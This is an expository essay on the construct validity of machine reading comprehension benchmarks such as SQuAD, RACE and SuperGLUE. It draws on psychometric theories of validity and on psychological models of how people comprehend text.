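# Do language benchmarks measure what they claim? Construct validity and the testing of machine reading comprehension

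## What a machine reading test is and what its score is taken to show

In machine reading comprehension, a program answers questions about a given text. Researchers test programs on this task much as schools test reading. They give a program passages and questions, count the right answers, and treat the count as a sign of how well the program understands what it reads. A benchmark is a fixed collection of such questions with a rule for marking the answers. After 2016, these benchmarks shaped much of the research on language processing, and by 2021 programs had scored higher than the human scores published with several of the best-known ones. Whether the programs' scores show that they understood the texts depends on what the benchmarks measured, which is harder to establish than a score.

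### The task and three datasets

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the task with a short passage on meteorology. The passage defines precipitation (a product of condensed water vapour that "falls under gravity"), lists its forms, and describes how droplets merge inside a cloud. One question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the correct answer is "gravity". To answer it, a reader has to find the right clause and see that "under" introduces a cause, not a place. The question, its passage and its answer together make one item.

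Every answer in the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) is a span, an unbroken run of words copied from the passage. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) lists this format, called span extraction, alongside multiple choice, filling in a blank, and free text. Free text is closest to ordinary questioning but the hardest to mark automatically, because a correct answer can be worded in many ways.

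Items also differ in who wrote them. *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension* (Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa, 2020) recounts that experts wrote the early, small datasets. Neural networks need far more examples, so dataset makers turned to cheaper sources. The CNN/Daily Mail team generated 1.4 million items automatically by blanking out names in summaries of news stories. The SQuAD team hired online crowd workers at $9 an hour, showed them paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles, and asked them to spend about four minutes on each paragraph, writing up to five questions. The instructions encouraged workers to use their own words, and the interface blocked copying and pasting. This produced 107,785 items.

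*RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) collected 97,687 four-option questions on 27,933 passages from English exams that teachers in China had written for pupils aged 12 to 18. One passage is set in an English village when the receiver of a letter paid the postage. A girl hands a letter back to the mailman, saying she cannot afford it. A gentleman pays for her, and she then explains that there is nothing in the letter: her fiancé had promised to put signs on the envelope, which told her that he was well and had found work. One question is why she handed the letter back. One of the wrong options is that she had no money for the postage, which is almost exactly what she told the mailman. The right one is that she already knew what the letter had to tell her. This question would be hard to write with a span of the passage as its answer. Crowd workers who sorted 500 RACE questions by type judged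 that 59.2% required reasoning within or across sentences; the comparable published figure for SQuAD was 20.5%.

MNLI, the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus, consists of sentence pairs instead of questions. In natural language inference, a program decides whether the first sentence (the premise) entails, contradicts or leaves open the second (the hypothesis). For example, "I am a lacto-vegetarian" leaves open whether the speaker enjoys cheese too much to give up dairy. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) took premises from ten genres of American English, including phone calls, travel guides and fiction. For each premise, a crowd worker wrote one sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. The corpus holds about 433,000 pairs. Four more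 workers labelled each test pair, and the answer key used the majority label among their four and the writer's own.

### How a score comes about

Dataset makers divide their items into a training set, from which a program learns, and a test set, which they use to score it. They usually also set aside a smaller development set for tuning. Rajpurkar and colleagues divided their articles at random, with 80% for training and 10% each for development and test. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. The test items are new to the program, but they come from the same source as the training items and were written by the same sort of people under the same instructions. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) describes this as the usual design of language benchmarks. MNLI differs slightly, because half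 of its test pairs come from five genres that the training set lacks. The best of the three models that Williams and colleagues tried scored 72.3% on the familiar genres and 72.1% on the unfamiliar ones. This suggests that new topics and styles did little to lower the model's accuracy, but crowd workers had written the hypotheses for both halves in much the same way.

Accuracy is the share of items a program gets right, and it means little without the chance level, the score that guessing would earn. On RACE, which has four options per question, random guessing scores 24.9%. On MNLI, a program that always gives the most common label scores about 36%. On SQuAD, choosing a random phrase from the passage scores 1.3%. A score of 40% is therefore barely above chance on MNLI, but on SQuAD it was the best result for a program in the 2016 paper that introduced the dataset.

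SQuAD also has to score answers that are nearly right, and it uses two measures. Exact match gives credit only when the program's answer matches a reference answer word for word, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Suppose the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the program answers "monsoon trough". Exact match is 0. Both of the program's words are in the reference answer, so precision is 1. They make up two of its four words, not counting "the", so recall is 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67.

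How a model was prepared for a test matters as much as how its answers are marked. Most language models are first pretrained to predict missing or following words in a huge body of text. Until about 2022, researchers usually then fine-tuned the model, training it further on the benchmark's own training set, often tens of thousands of items, before giving it the test. Testers can instead prompt a current large language model by giving it the passage and the question, perhaps with a few solved examples, without changing its parameters. A fine-tuned model has trained on many items written by the same people who wrote the test, so it can learn their habits as well as the skill (later sections call the traces of such habits annotation artefacts). A prompted model has not had this training, but its score can change with the prompt. In *LLMs Struggle with Abstract Meaning Comprehension More Than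 Expected* (2026), which reports multiple-choice tests of models from 2024 and earlier, the small model Gemma 2 9B scored below 66% with no solved examples and 73.6% with two.

### From the score to comprehension

Burges (2013), in *Towards the Machine Comprehension of Text*, proposed a definition that Sugawara and colleagues later adopted as the general one. Under this definition, a machine comprehends a passage if it can answer every question about it that a majority of native speakers can answer correctly. Each answer must be a string of words that those speakers would accept, with nothing irrelevant in it.

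The definition concerns only the machine's behaviour, not how it finds its answers. This is plausible because the definition covers "any" question. A trick that works on the five questions a crowd worker wrote would presumably fail on some further question, and it would be hard to argue that a machine that never failed relied on tricks. But a benchmark contains only those five questions, so inferring comprehension from a high score requires assuming that the items are a fair sample of what competent readers could ask, and that a program can hardly do well on them without understanding the text. Test theorists call the support for interpreting a score this way construct validity.

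Makers of benchmarks have often openly inferred comprehension from scores. Lai and colleagues argue that because teachers designed the RACE questions to test human readers, the dataset is "a relatively accurate indicator" of comprehension in machines. Sugawara and colleagues disagree, writing that even human-level accuracy does not prove that a model comprehends. Burges had already reported results from MCTest, a set of 660 stories at the reading level of a seven-year-old, with four-option questions on which guessing earns 25%. A simple baseline that matched words between question, options and story got about 60%, and nobody would say that it had understood the stories. A defender of the inference can answer that 60% is not a high score and that only results near the human level were ever meant to count, but this answer relies heavily on the human level as a standard.

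### Beating the human baseline

SQuAD 2, released in 2018, added more than 50,000 questions that look answerable but are not, and a program must abstain from answering these. On Stanford University's leaderboard, people score 86.8 on exact match and 89.5 on F1. The best entry of May 2018 had an F1 of 66.3. By 20 March 2019, a system built on BERT, Google's pretrained language model, had passed people on both measures (by 0.02 points on F1). In June 2021, the top entry scored 90.9 on exact match and 93.2 on F1.

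Models also reached the human baseline on SuperGLUE, a bundle of harder language tasks that includes reading and inference tests. When the benchmark appeared in 2019, the best model scored nearly 20 points below people, according to VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance*. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its model DeBERTa had scored 89.9 against a human baseline of 89.8, and added that the model was "by no means" at the human level of language understanding. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when scores leave too little room for improvement to distinguish better systems from worse ones. Bowman and Dahl recall that the makers of SuperGLUE had to turn away most of the tasks colleagues offered because BERT already did as well on them as a majority vote of crowd workers.

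Fine-tuned models set these records. GPT-3, which OpenAI prompted with a few examples, scored 71.3 on SuperGLUE, according to a chart in Microsoft's slides *DeBERTa*. In early 2023, ChatGPT still scored well below humans on several of the tasks.

The most thorough criticism of the human scores comes from Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* In seven of SuperGLUE's ten tasks, people had answered only part of the test set that the machines answered in full. For BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, people answered 100 of the 3,245 items. An accuracy of 89% on 100 items has a standard error of about three percentage points, and the best system's lead over people on BoolQ was 3.4 points. The workers' pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and nobody had recorded it for MultiRC, a reading task where people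 got 18.2% wrong. The scoring rules also varied between tasks. In some, five workers voted on each item, while in another the researchers averaged individual scores.

For the original SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues took the second worker's answer to each question as the human attempt and used the remaining answers as the key. Their human F1 on the test set was 86.8%, and most mismatches came from including or leaving out inessential words. Such choices of method can change the human score considerably. *NewsQA* (2016), the report on a rival dataset, cites a human F1 of 0.905 from Rajpurkar and colleagues and gives 0.807 by another method. Whether machines have beaten people at RACE also depends on which figure is used for comparison. Crowd workers scored 73.3%, but Lai and colleagues also published a "ceiling" of 94.5%, which is the share of questions they judged valid and not a score that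 any reader obtained. Declerck and colleagues put the best system almost 20 points above the crowd workers, which would still leave it below the ceiling.

The comparison does not always favour the machines. A vote among five workers will usually beat a single reader, so some of the human figures are probably too high for an ordinary person. Declerck and colleagues accept that their criticism removes the evidence for superhuman performance but does not show that people are better.

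They also object to the answer keys. One BoolQ passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the key to "is it bad to wash your hair with shower gel" is "true". A MultiRC item counts "Mass of the object" as correct and "The object's mass" as incorrect. Another SuperGLUE task asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. When 25 people at a Copenhagen conference judged six of its items, the majority disagreed with the key on three.

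A faulty answer key can hurt people's scores more than machines', as Bowman and Dahl explain. Suppose that 60% of readers think eating a burrito does not entail eating a sandwich and 40% think it does. The key is set by majority vote, so it will most likely be "no". A person who gives an honest judgement agrees with it 60% of the time, while a model can agree nearly always by predicting the majority's answer, having learned from the training set how most people label such pairs. Declerck and colleagues cite a study of GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, that supports this. When the test was limited to items on which five people agreed, the gap between people and systems shifted by more than three points in people's favour, and on some tasks the systems scored lower than they had on the full test.

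Standards for human baselines have improved, but practice lags behind. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. *HumanVQA* (2026) found that 49 of 101 reports on benchmarks combining images and text included a human baseline, and only one of those 49 mentioned a time limit.

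Developers have largely moved on from reading tests. In its list of milestones, *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) gives a GLUE score for BERT, scores on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) for GPT-3 and GPT-4, and scores on SWE-bench Verified for the models of 2026. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to read a written description of a fault in real software and repair it, so the score mixes reading with programming.

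In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) retried the saturated tests by prompting the best models available in January 2025. They inspected every sampled item that at least one model got wrong, and found problems in up to 30% of the items from three reading datasets, including SQuAD 2. A worker had written one question, "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", by changing "is" to "isn't" to make an answerable question unanswerable. On most of the fifteen benchmarks they examined, which were not all reading tests, faulty items accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures, but the rest were real. On most of the cleaned tests, no model got everything right, and several models, when asked which of two events came second, named the first more than 85% of the time. Newer models have replaced all of these, so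 the particular mistakes may be gone, but they had gone unnoticed on tests that the field considered solved.

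## What it means for a test to measure an ability

Nobody can observe reading comprehension directly, so testers infer it from the answers people give. Psychologists call such an attribute a construct. Psychometrics, the study of the quality of psychological measurement, is largely about when these inferences hold.

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a framework for judging claims about AI systems, uses the definition of validity in the 2014 American standards for educational and psychological testing: the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. When the interpretation names a construct, this is called construct validity. A claim needs more support the further it goes beyond the answers themselves. "This program understands what it reads" needs far more support than "this program answered 90% of the SQuAD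 questions correctly," which needs very little.

### Reliability, face validity and criterion validity

Reliability is agreement between repeated measurements. If a class takes two versions of a reading test a week apart and the pupils finish in nearly the same order both times, the test is reliable. But this agreement does not show what the test measures. Suppose a program always picks the option that shares the most words with the passage. It will get almost the same score on two random halves of a large test, but that score reliably measures how well word matching works on the test.

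Face validity is the impression that a test measures what it claims to. RACE has high face validity because its passages and questions come from school English exams. But face validity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a test to measure what it claims to. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) points out that a rising column of mercury does not look like a measure of hotness. People came to trust the thermometer because it roughly agreed with their sense of heat and then gave more regular results than that sense did, for instance on melting points.

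A test has criterion validity when its scores correlate with an outcome the tester cares about. A college might check whether reading scores at admission predict grades in first-year history (predictive validity), or whether a short multiple-choice test agrees with a long oral examination given the same day (concurrent validity). A law firm could check whether a benchmark score predicts how accurately a program finds clauses in the firm's own contracts. If it does, the firm can use the benchmark without asking what ability the score reflects. But a researcher who wants to know whether the program comprehends has no outcome to check against, since history grades also depend on effort and memory, and finding clauses may require little understanding.

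Cronbach and Meehl also describe content validity, which a tester establishes by defining a universe of possible items and sampling from it systematically. Under Burges's definition of machine comprehension, the universe is every question that most native speakers can answer, and a benchmark is a sample of those questions. Content validity is enough only if everyone agrees that the universe defines the ability. Anyone who thinks it matters how a machine finds its answers will reject that definition and ask for evidence of construct validity.

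### A construct as a place in a network

Cronbach and Meehl's central idea is that scientists say what something is by stating the laws in which it occurs. They call a system of such laws a nomological network, from the Greek word for law. The laws connect observations with each other, constructs with observations, and constructs with each other. They may be merely statistical, but some must involve observations, or nobody could test the network. A construct such as anxiety gets its meaning from its place in the network.

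"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" illustrates validation with an imaginary test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together in a perfect linear relation, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.) If the tester claims only that the test predicts sweating, the correlation needs no further interpretation. If the tester claims that it measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. Further results can help decide between these two interpretations. Scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.55 with how badly students think after painful electric shocks, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. A theory of anxiety can explain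 this pattern more easily than ambition can.

A network for reading comprehension might include the claims that people who understand a passage can retell it in their own words, that people understand less when many of the words are new to them, that they answer questions about a passage much worse if they haven't read it, and that handwriting is unrelated to comprehension. Once a tester treats a test score as a measure of comprehension, each of these claims becomes a prediction about the score.

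Cronbach and Meehl accept many kinds of evidence besides correlations. One is the effect of coaching. If coaching improves pupils' schoolwork along with their scores, the rise in scores counts in the test's favour, but if it improves only the scores, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. Fine-tuning a model on a benchmark's training set is a kind of coaching, and it can be checked the same way, by testing whether the model also reads better outside the benchmark. Another kind of evidence comes from watching how people arrive at their answers. If pupils fail a mathematics test because they misread the questions, their low scores don't show that they are poor at mathematics.

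This evidence supports a degree of validity, which a tester can sometimes roughly quantify. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common. Suppose researchers define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16% of the creativity test's reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with performance on a relevant laboratory problem, 36% is a tentative lower bound on the share that creativity accounts for. The true share would then lie between 36% and 84%, a wide range that Cronbach and Meehl expect only further studies to narrow.

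When a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed. A test's developer can therefore always blame the theory. To guard against this, Cronbach and Meehl require fresh data after any change to the test or the theory. They also advise people to stop using a published test when the evidence is essentially negative. But according to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few psychologists use nomological networks to quantify construct validity, which remains unknown for many popular measures.

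### Which correlations should be high and which low

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned part of this programme into a procedure. They note that every test combines an ability with a method of testing it. A multiple-choice reading test measures reading, but also skills that help with multiple choice, such as ruling out implausible options. Two multiple-choice tests may therefore correlate only because they share a format. To separate the ability from the method, a tester has to measure at least two abilities, each by at least two methods, and correlate every test with every other.

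The numbers in the following table are invented. They show how the results might look if a large group of pupils took a reading test and an arithmetic test, each in a multiple-choice version and a version with written answers.

| | Reading, multiple choice | Arithmetic, multiple choice | Reading, written | Arithmetic, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, multiple choice | (0.90) | | | |
| Arithmetic, multiple choice | 0.40 | (0.88) | | |
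| Reading, written | 0.65 | 0.25 | (0.85) | |
| Arithmetic, written | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.38 | (0.87) |

The values in brackets are reliabilities, the correlation of each test with a repetition of itself. The values 0.65 and 0.62 should be high because they compare tests of the same ability in different formats, and high values there are convergent evidence. The values 0.25 and 0.22 should be the lowest because the tests share neither ability nor format. The values 0.40 and 0.38 compare tests of different abilities in the same format, and they should be lower than 0.65 and 0.62. If these last four values are low, they are discriminant evidence that the reading tests measure something other than arithmetic. The difference between the 0.40 and 0.38 pair and the 0.25 and 0.22 pair shows roughly how much the shared format adds to the correlation. Campbell and Fiske also want the abilities to relate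 to each other in the same pattern whatever the method, but a tester needs at least three abilities to check this.

If 0.65 and 0.40 were swapped, the multiple-choice reading test would agree better with multiple-choice arithmetic than with the other reading test, and it would be hard to call it a reading test. Campbell and Fiske reprint a much worse case from real data, a 1934 study of schoolchildren's courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive. Each trait was measured twice, by classmates' ratings and by a word-association test. The ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, while the two measures of the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16. So the ratings had very little to do with the particular trait they were meant to measure.

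Campbell and Fiske define reliability as agreement between measurements of the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement when the methods are as different as possible. An i.i.d. test set is close to a test of reliability, because its items are so similar to the training items.

Researchers have begun to apply these criteria to AI models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines 56 benchmarks on the principle that benchmarks for the same concept should rank models similarly, and should agree more closely than benchmarks for different concepts. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies both criteria to capabilities that have many benchmarks, such as mathematical reasoning, and expresses them in a statistical model of hidden factors (a later section explains factor analysis). Discriminant evidence may be hard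 to find for AI models, because if each new model beats the last at nearly everything, benchmarks of quite different abilities will correlate strongly.

It can also be unclear what counts as ability and what counts as method. Campbell and Fiske say that this depends on what the tester wants to measure. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, a recent attempt to modernise their procedure, still lists the unclear line between trait and method as an obstacle to using it. On RACE, for example, a test-taker can rule out a wrong option by reading the passage carefully or just by having a sense of how teachers write wrong options.

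### Messick's two threats

Textbooks had long treated content, criterion and construct validity as three separate types, any of which could substitute for the others. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, brings them together. He argues that validity is a property of the meaning people give to scores, not of the test itself. Content coverage and correlations with outcomes are both evidence about that meaning. Cronbach and Meehl had already written that one validates "only a principle for making inferences", but Messick goes further by including the consequences of using the scores.

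In his account, two things threaten every test. One is construct underrepresentation, which means that the test leaves out important parts of the ability. SQuAD does this by accepting only spans of the passage as answers, which rules out questions like the one about the girl's letter in RACE.

Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores caused by something other than the ability being tested. It can make a test too hard. For example, a history test may use such difficult prose that poor readers fail it, or an answer key may reject a correct answer because of its wording, as the MultiRC key did. It can also make a test too easy. Messick's example is a reading test whose passage some of the readers already know well. The same problem arises when a language model trained on Wikipedia is tested on SQuAD, whose passages come from Wikipedia.

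What counts as irrelevant depends on how the tester defines the construct, which Messick calls "tricky and contentious". Background knowledge is a difficult case for reading tests. People use it to make sense of a text, so a test that excluded it entirely would leave out part of comprehension. But if a program can answer from knowledge alone, its score doesn't show whether it understood the passage. Sugawara and colleagues suggest using fictional or counterfactual passages to measure reading without relying on factual knowledge. Readers still need to know how the world usually works to follow such a passage, but they can't already know what happens in it.

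### Six aspects of validity in a reading dataset

Messick sorts the evidence for validity into six aspects, and Sugawara and colleagues work out what each would require of a machine reading dataset.

For the content aspect of validity, Messick asks for tasks that are relevant to the ability and represent all its important parts. For a reading dataset, this means questions on the whole range of skills that comprehension involves, from working out the grammar of a sentence to following a character's plans. Sugawara and colleagues think most datasets don't test skills of the latter kind well. To judge coverage, a dataset maker first needs a theory of what the parts of comprehension are.

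Sugawara and colleagues attach most importance to the substantive aspect, which concerns whether test-takers use the process that an item is meant to engage. In one of their examples, a princess climbs out of a tower while her mother sleeps, wanders a good way and finally goes into a forest. The question is where she wandered after escaping. A reader who understands the story works out that "she" is the princess and that climbing out was the escape. But a program might just look for a place, because the question begins with "where", and return "forest". The dataset therefore has to provide evidence of how a program reached its answers, either through questions that cannot be answered by such shortcuts (a later section describes how to build them) or by asking for the steps of the reasoning. With human test-takers, Messick can draw on eye movements, response times and what people say when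 they think aloud.

The structural aspect concerns scoring. Messick wants testers to combine answers into a score in a way that matches how the parts of the ability fit together. A single accuracy figure lets strength in one skill make up for weakness in another, so a program that matches names well but cannot follow causes may score the same as one with the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Sugawara and colleagues ask for several measures that correspond to steps in comprehension. Their example is HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions draw on several passages. Programs must identify the sentences that support an answer as well as give the answer.

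Generalizability is how far a score holds beyond the particular items, occasions and markers used. Datasets need answer keys that reflect real ambiguity, which a majority vote among crowd workers hides. People who use the datasets need results that other researchers can reproduce and findings that carry over to other datasets. Sugawara and colleagues cite evidence that programs that succeed at answering questions without a given passage may only have memorised facts specific to one dataset.

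For the external aspect, Sugawara and colleagues compare reading scores with scores on other language tasks, and expect a program that reads well to do reasonably well on those too. Messick requires such correlations, but he also requires low correlations with theoretically distinct abilities, and regards these as particularly important for ruling out rival explanations. A dataset could meet Sugawara and colleagues' expectation simply because better models do better on every task.

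They also change the consequential aspect. For Messick, it covers the good and bad effects of interpreting and using scores, and he is particularly concerned that nobody should suffer because of a flaw in the test. Sugawara and colleagues apply it to the practical use of a successful program. They ask dataset makers to consider whether the program withstands inputs designed to fool it and whether the program or the dataset has social biases. These questions are reasonable, but they concern the program's behaviour more than the use of its score. Salaudeen and colleagues give an example closer to Messick's meaning. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, so a benchmark that misses the risk could create a false sense of security.

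Sugawara and colleagues conclude that dataset makers should write a rubric stating which kinds of comprehension they expect to test, as teachers write rubrics for marking.

### Borsboom's causal account

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that all this makes validity far too complicated. They consider a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. A thermometer is valid because heat exists and makes the mercury expand. Hood (2009) explains in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism* that Borsboom treats validity as a property of measuring instruments, while Messick treats it as a property of inferences.

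Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh (2003), in *Validity and Truth*, separate what it means for a test to be valid from how anyone can know that it is, how to investigate its validity, and when people should use its scores. They complain that theorists have given the first question very little attention. They argue that correlations might be evidence of validity but could never constitute it. Suppose that a vocabulary test ranks pupils in almost the same order as a good comprehension test, because children who read a lot do well on both. Its scores would correlate strongly with comprehension scores, but differences in vocabulary would produce them.

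The causal account fits a common worry about benchmarks. If programs score differently on a reading test because some are better at matching words, the test does not measure comprehension in those programs, whatever its scores correlate with. The same questions might still be valid for the schoolchildren they were written for, because different processes may produce children's scores. Borsboom and colleagues therefore want validation research to focus on how an attribute affects scores rather than on how it relates to other attributes. This is close to Messick's substantive aspect, except that they treat it as the whole of validity.

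### Which account suits language models?

The philosopher Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that Cronbach and Meehl's account is the best available for language models. His main example is reasoning, but most of the argument also applies to reading. He starts from the premise that words such as "reasoning" keep their human meaning when applied to models, so someone who hears that a model reasons well will expect it to behave like a person who reasons well across many situations. Researchers who use the word therefore need to explain what connects it to a benchmark score.

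Freiesleben's next premise is that the causal account assumes too much. It requires reasoning to exist inside the model and cause the scores, and it is unclear what that would mean. Defenders can point to mechanistic interpretability, the search for the internal components that produce a model's behaviour. He replies that its results mostly concern narrow matters, such as where a model stores facts about Paris or how it adds numbers, and do not yet cover anything as broad as reasoning. Defenders could instead identify a capability with the behaviour itself, but one kind of behaviour does not generally cause another. He thinks the causal account would then be reduced to a set of statistical relations, much like a nomological network.

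Borsboom's side could also accept the difficulty and conclude that nobody can measure reasoning in a model. Freiesleben finds this too restrictive, because talk of capabilities helps people describe and predict what models do. A defender of Borsboom might answer that prediction requires only criterion validity. But Cronbach and Meehl argue that a counsellor often has to predict behaviour in situations nobody has studied, and needs a general construct to do so. People who deploy language models are often in the same position.

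A tester can also run a more modest causal test, which needs no theory of a model's inner parts, by changing one fact in a passage and seeing whether the answer changes as it should. This would show whether the content of the passage affects the answer, which correlations between benchmarks cannot show, though it would not establish that comprehension exists as an attribute of the model.

Freiesleben argues that Messick's account, which centres on justifying inferences, says too little about what the construct is. He also argues that including ethics and consequences makes validity so broad that it is hard to say where anyone establishes it. He adds that Michael Kane, who developed Messick's approach into a theory of validity arguments (discussed in a later section), accepts that theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network. The objection about breadth has some force, but the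 one about constructs seems unfair. Messick's content aspect requires a theory of the domain, his external aspect requires convergent and discriminant correlations, and he uses the term "nomological network" himself. Freiesleben accepts that the two accounts may be complementary, so he and Messick disagree largely about where to begin.

Freiesleben's positive argument is that a network gives a construct a definite meaning without requiring it to exist as a thing inside the model. Borsboom had objected that few psychological terms, if any, have a network rich enough to identify them unambiguously. Freiesleben answers that psychologists have trouble building rich networks because they cannot easily test the same people on dozens of abilities, while researchers can run one model on as many benchmarks as they like. This makes data easy to collect, but a network also needs well-supported laws,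 and more scores do not provide these by themselves.

Freiesleben would take the first network from human psychology. For reasoning, he proposes the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which arranges mental abilities in three levels, with narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning above them, and a general factor at the top. Researchers would build a benchmark for each task, combine the results into capability scores, and check whether these correlate as the theory predicts. He admits that applying relations found in people to language models is a substantial assumption. Some studies suggest that models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which the theory would not predict. This may mean that the reasoning benchmark is bad or that the theory does not fit models. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still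 immature.

The procedure checks the choice of items and the correlations between scores, but it has no step for studying how a model arrives at its answers, which Cronbach and Meehl thought was one of the best ways to find out what a test measures. This omission matters for reading tests because several benchmarks may all reward the same kind of word matching. Their scores could then agree closely, and even correlate with other abilities much as comprehension should. Borsboom's demand for a cause and Messick's substantive aspect both address this problem.

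Freiesleben also advises researchers to draw up the network before writing any test questions. For reading, that means starting with what psychologists know about how people understand text.

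## What comprehension is, according to the psychology of reading

Someone who has understood a text can do more than repeat it. After reading "The turtle sat on a log. A fish swam under the log", most people see at once that the turtle was above the fish, although neither sentence says so. Kintsch and Rawson, in *Comprehension*, an overview of psychological research on reading, point out that a reader could infer this from the rule that whatever is above an object is also above anything beneath that object. Most people don't need the rule, because they can picture the scene. Kintsch and Rawson therefore compare skilled reading to perception rather than problem solving, and hold that readers reason deliberately only when ordinary understanding fails.

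*The role of knowledge in discourse comprehension* (Kintsch, 1988) set out the construction–integration model, a theory of how readers form such a picture. In this model, readers represent a text at three levels.

### Three levels in one short passage

The surface structure consists of the words and their grammar. A reader of the turtle passage recognises each word and works out that "turtle" is the subject of "sat". This is enough to answer "What sat on a log?", because the question repeats the words of the passage.

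The textbase is the meaning the text expresses. It consists of propositions, which are small units of meaning. The turtle passage has two, roughly SIT-ON (turtle, log) and SWIM-UNDER (fish, log). To connect them, the reader has to infer from "the log" in the second sentence that both concern the same log. In a longer text, common topics also connect whole sections.

The situation model is the reader's representation of what the text describes. For this passage, it is a scene in which a log lies in water with a turtle on top and a fish underneath. The passage never mentions water, but readers supply it because they know where fish swim. They can then answer questions that they couldn't answer from the propositions alone, such as which animal is more likely to be dry.

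A reader can have a good textbase and a poor situation model. Kintsch and Rawson illustrate this with a text explaining that blood in the heart flows down from the atria to the ventricles through valves that open in one direction. A reader with only a textbase could recite the text's sentences and report that they are about valves. But to work out how the heart functions, the reader must combine them with knowledge of how the four chambers are arranged. A test that covers only what the sentences state can't distinguish a reader who has done this from one who hasn't.

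Kintsch and Rawson use the levels to classify information and don't claim that the mind stores each one separately. Readers use knowledge of the world even to build the textbase. For example, if a text says that Scott watched Henry fall down some stairs and the next sentence is "He ran for a doctor", readers take "he" to be Scott, because someone who has just fallen down stairs is unlikely to run.

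### Construction and integration

Earlier theories held that readers use schemas, general knowledge of familiar situations such as eating in a restaurant. A schema allowed the inferences that fitted it and blocked the rest. Kintsch (2005) writes in *An Overview of Top-Down and Bottom-Up Effects in Comprehension* that readers turned out to be much more flexible than that, so his model has two phases.

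In the construction phase, the reader forms propositions from the words, and these activate related knowledge whether or not it is relevant. The word "log" may activate both the meaning "piece of wood" and the meaning "ship's record book". In the integration phase, items that fit together strengthen each other while the others lose activation, until activation levels stabilize.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this can work. Suppose the two statements in the turtle passage and the "wood" meaning of "log" all support each other with strength 1. The "record book" meaning and the turtle statement support each other with strength 0.5, because a turtle could sit on a book, but the fish statement does not support that meaning. The two meanings inhibit each other with strength −1, and each item supports itself with strength 1. In each round, an item's new activation is the sum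 of the activations of the items linked to it, each multiplied by the strength of the link. Negative sums become 0, and every sum is then divided by the largest one to keep the values between 0 and 1.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The turtle sat on the log | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The fish swam under the log | 1 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| The log is a piece of wood | 1 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
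| The log is a record book | 1 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0 |

After three rounds the wrong meaning has gone, although no rule excluded it in advance.

Schemas still matter in this model. Kintsch describes an eight-sentence story about a woman who becomes annoyed on a trip to the grocery store. Knowledge of grocery shopping connects to so many propositions in the story that it becomes the most active item. If another sentence mentions that she was surprised by how much she had to pay, the reader knows that she paid at the checkout. But her annoyance, which is not part of a normal shopping trip, also stays in the representation, so the situation model represents this particular trip and not just shopping trips in general, as a schema does.

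### What readers keep track of

Sugawara and colleagues adopt five dimensions that the psychologists Rolf Zwaan and Gabriel Radvansky published in 1998, by which readers organise a situation model: time, space, causation, intention and objects. In the RACE story about the letter, for instance, a reader has to keep in mind that the girl saw the envelope before she handed it back (time), that the signs on it made the letter unnecessary (causation), and that she wanted news of her fiancé without paying (intention).

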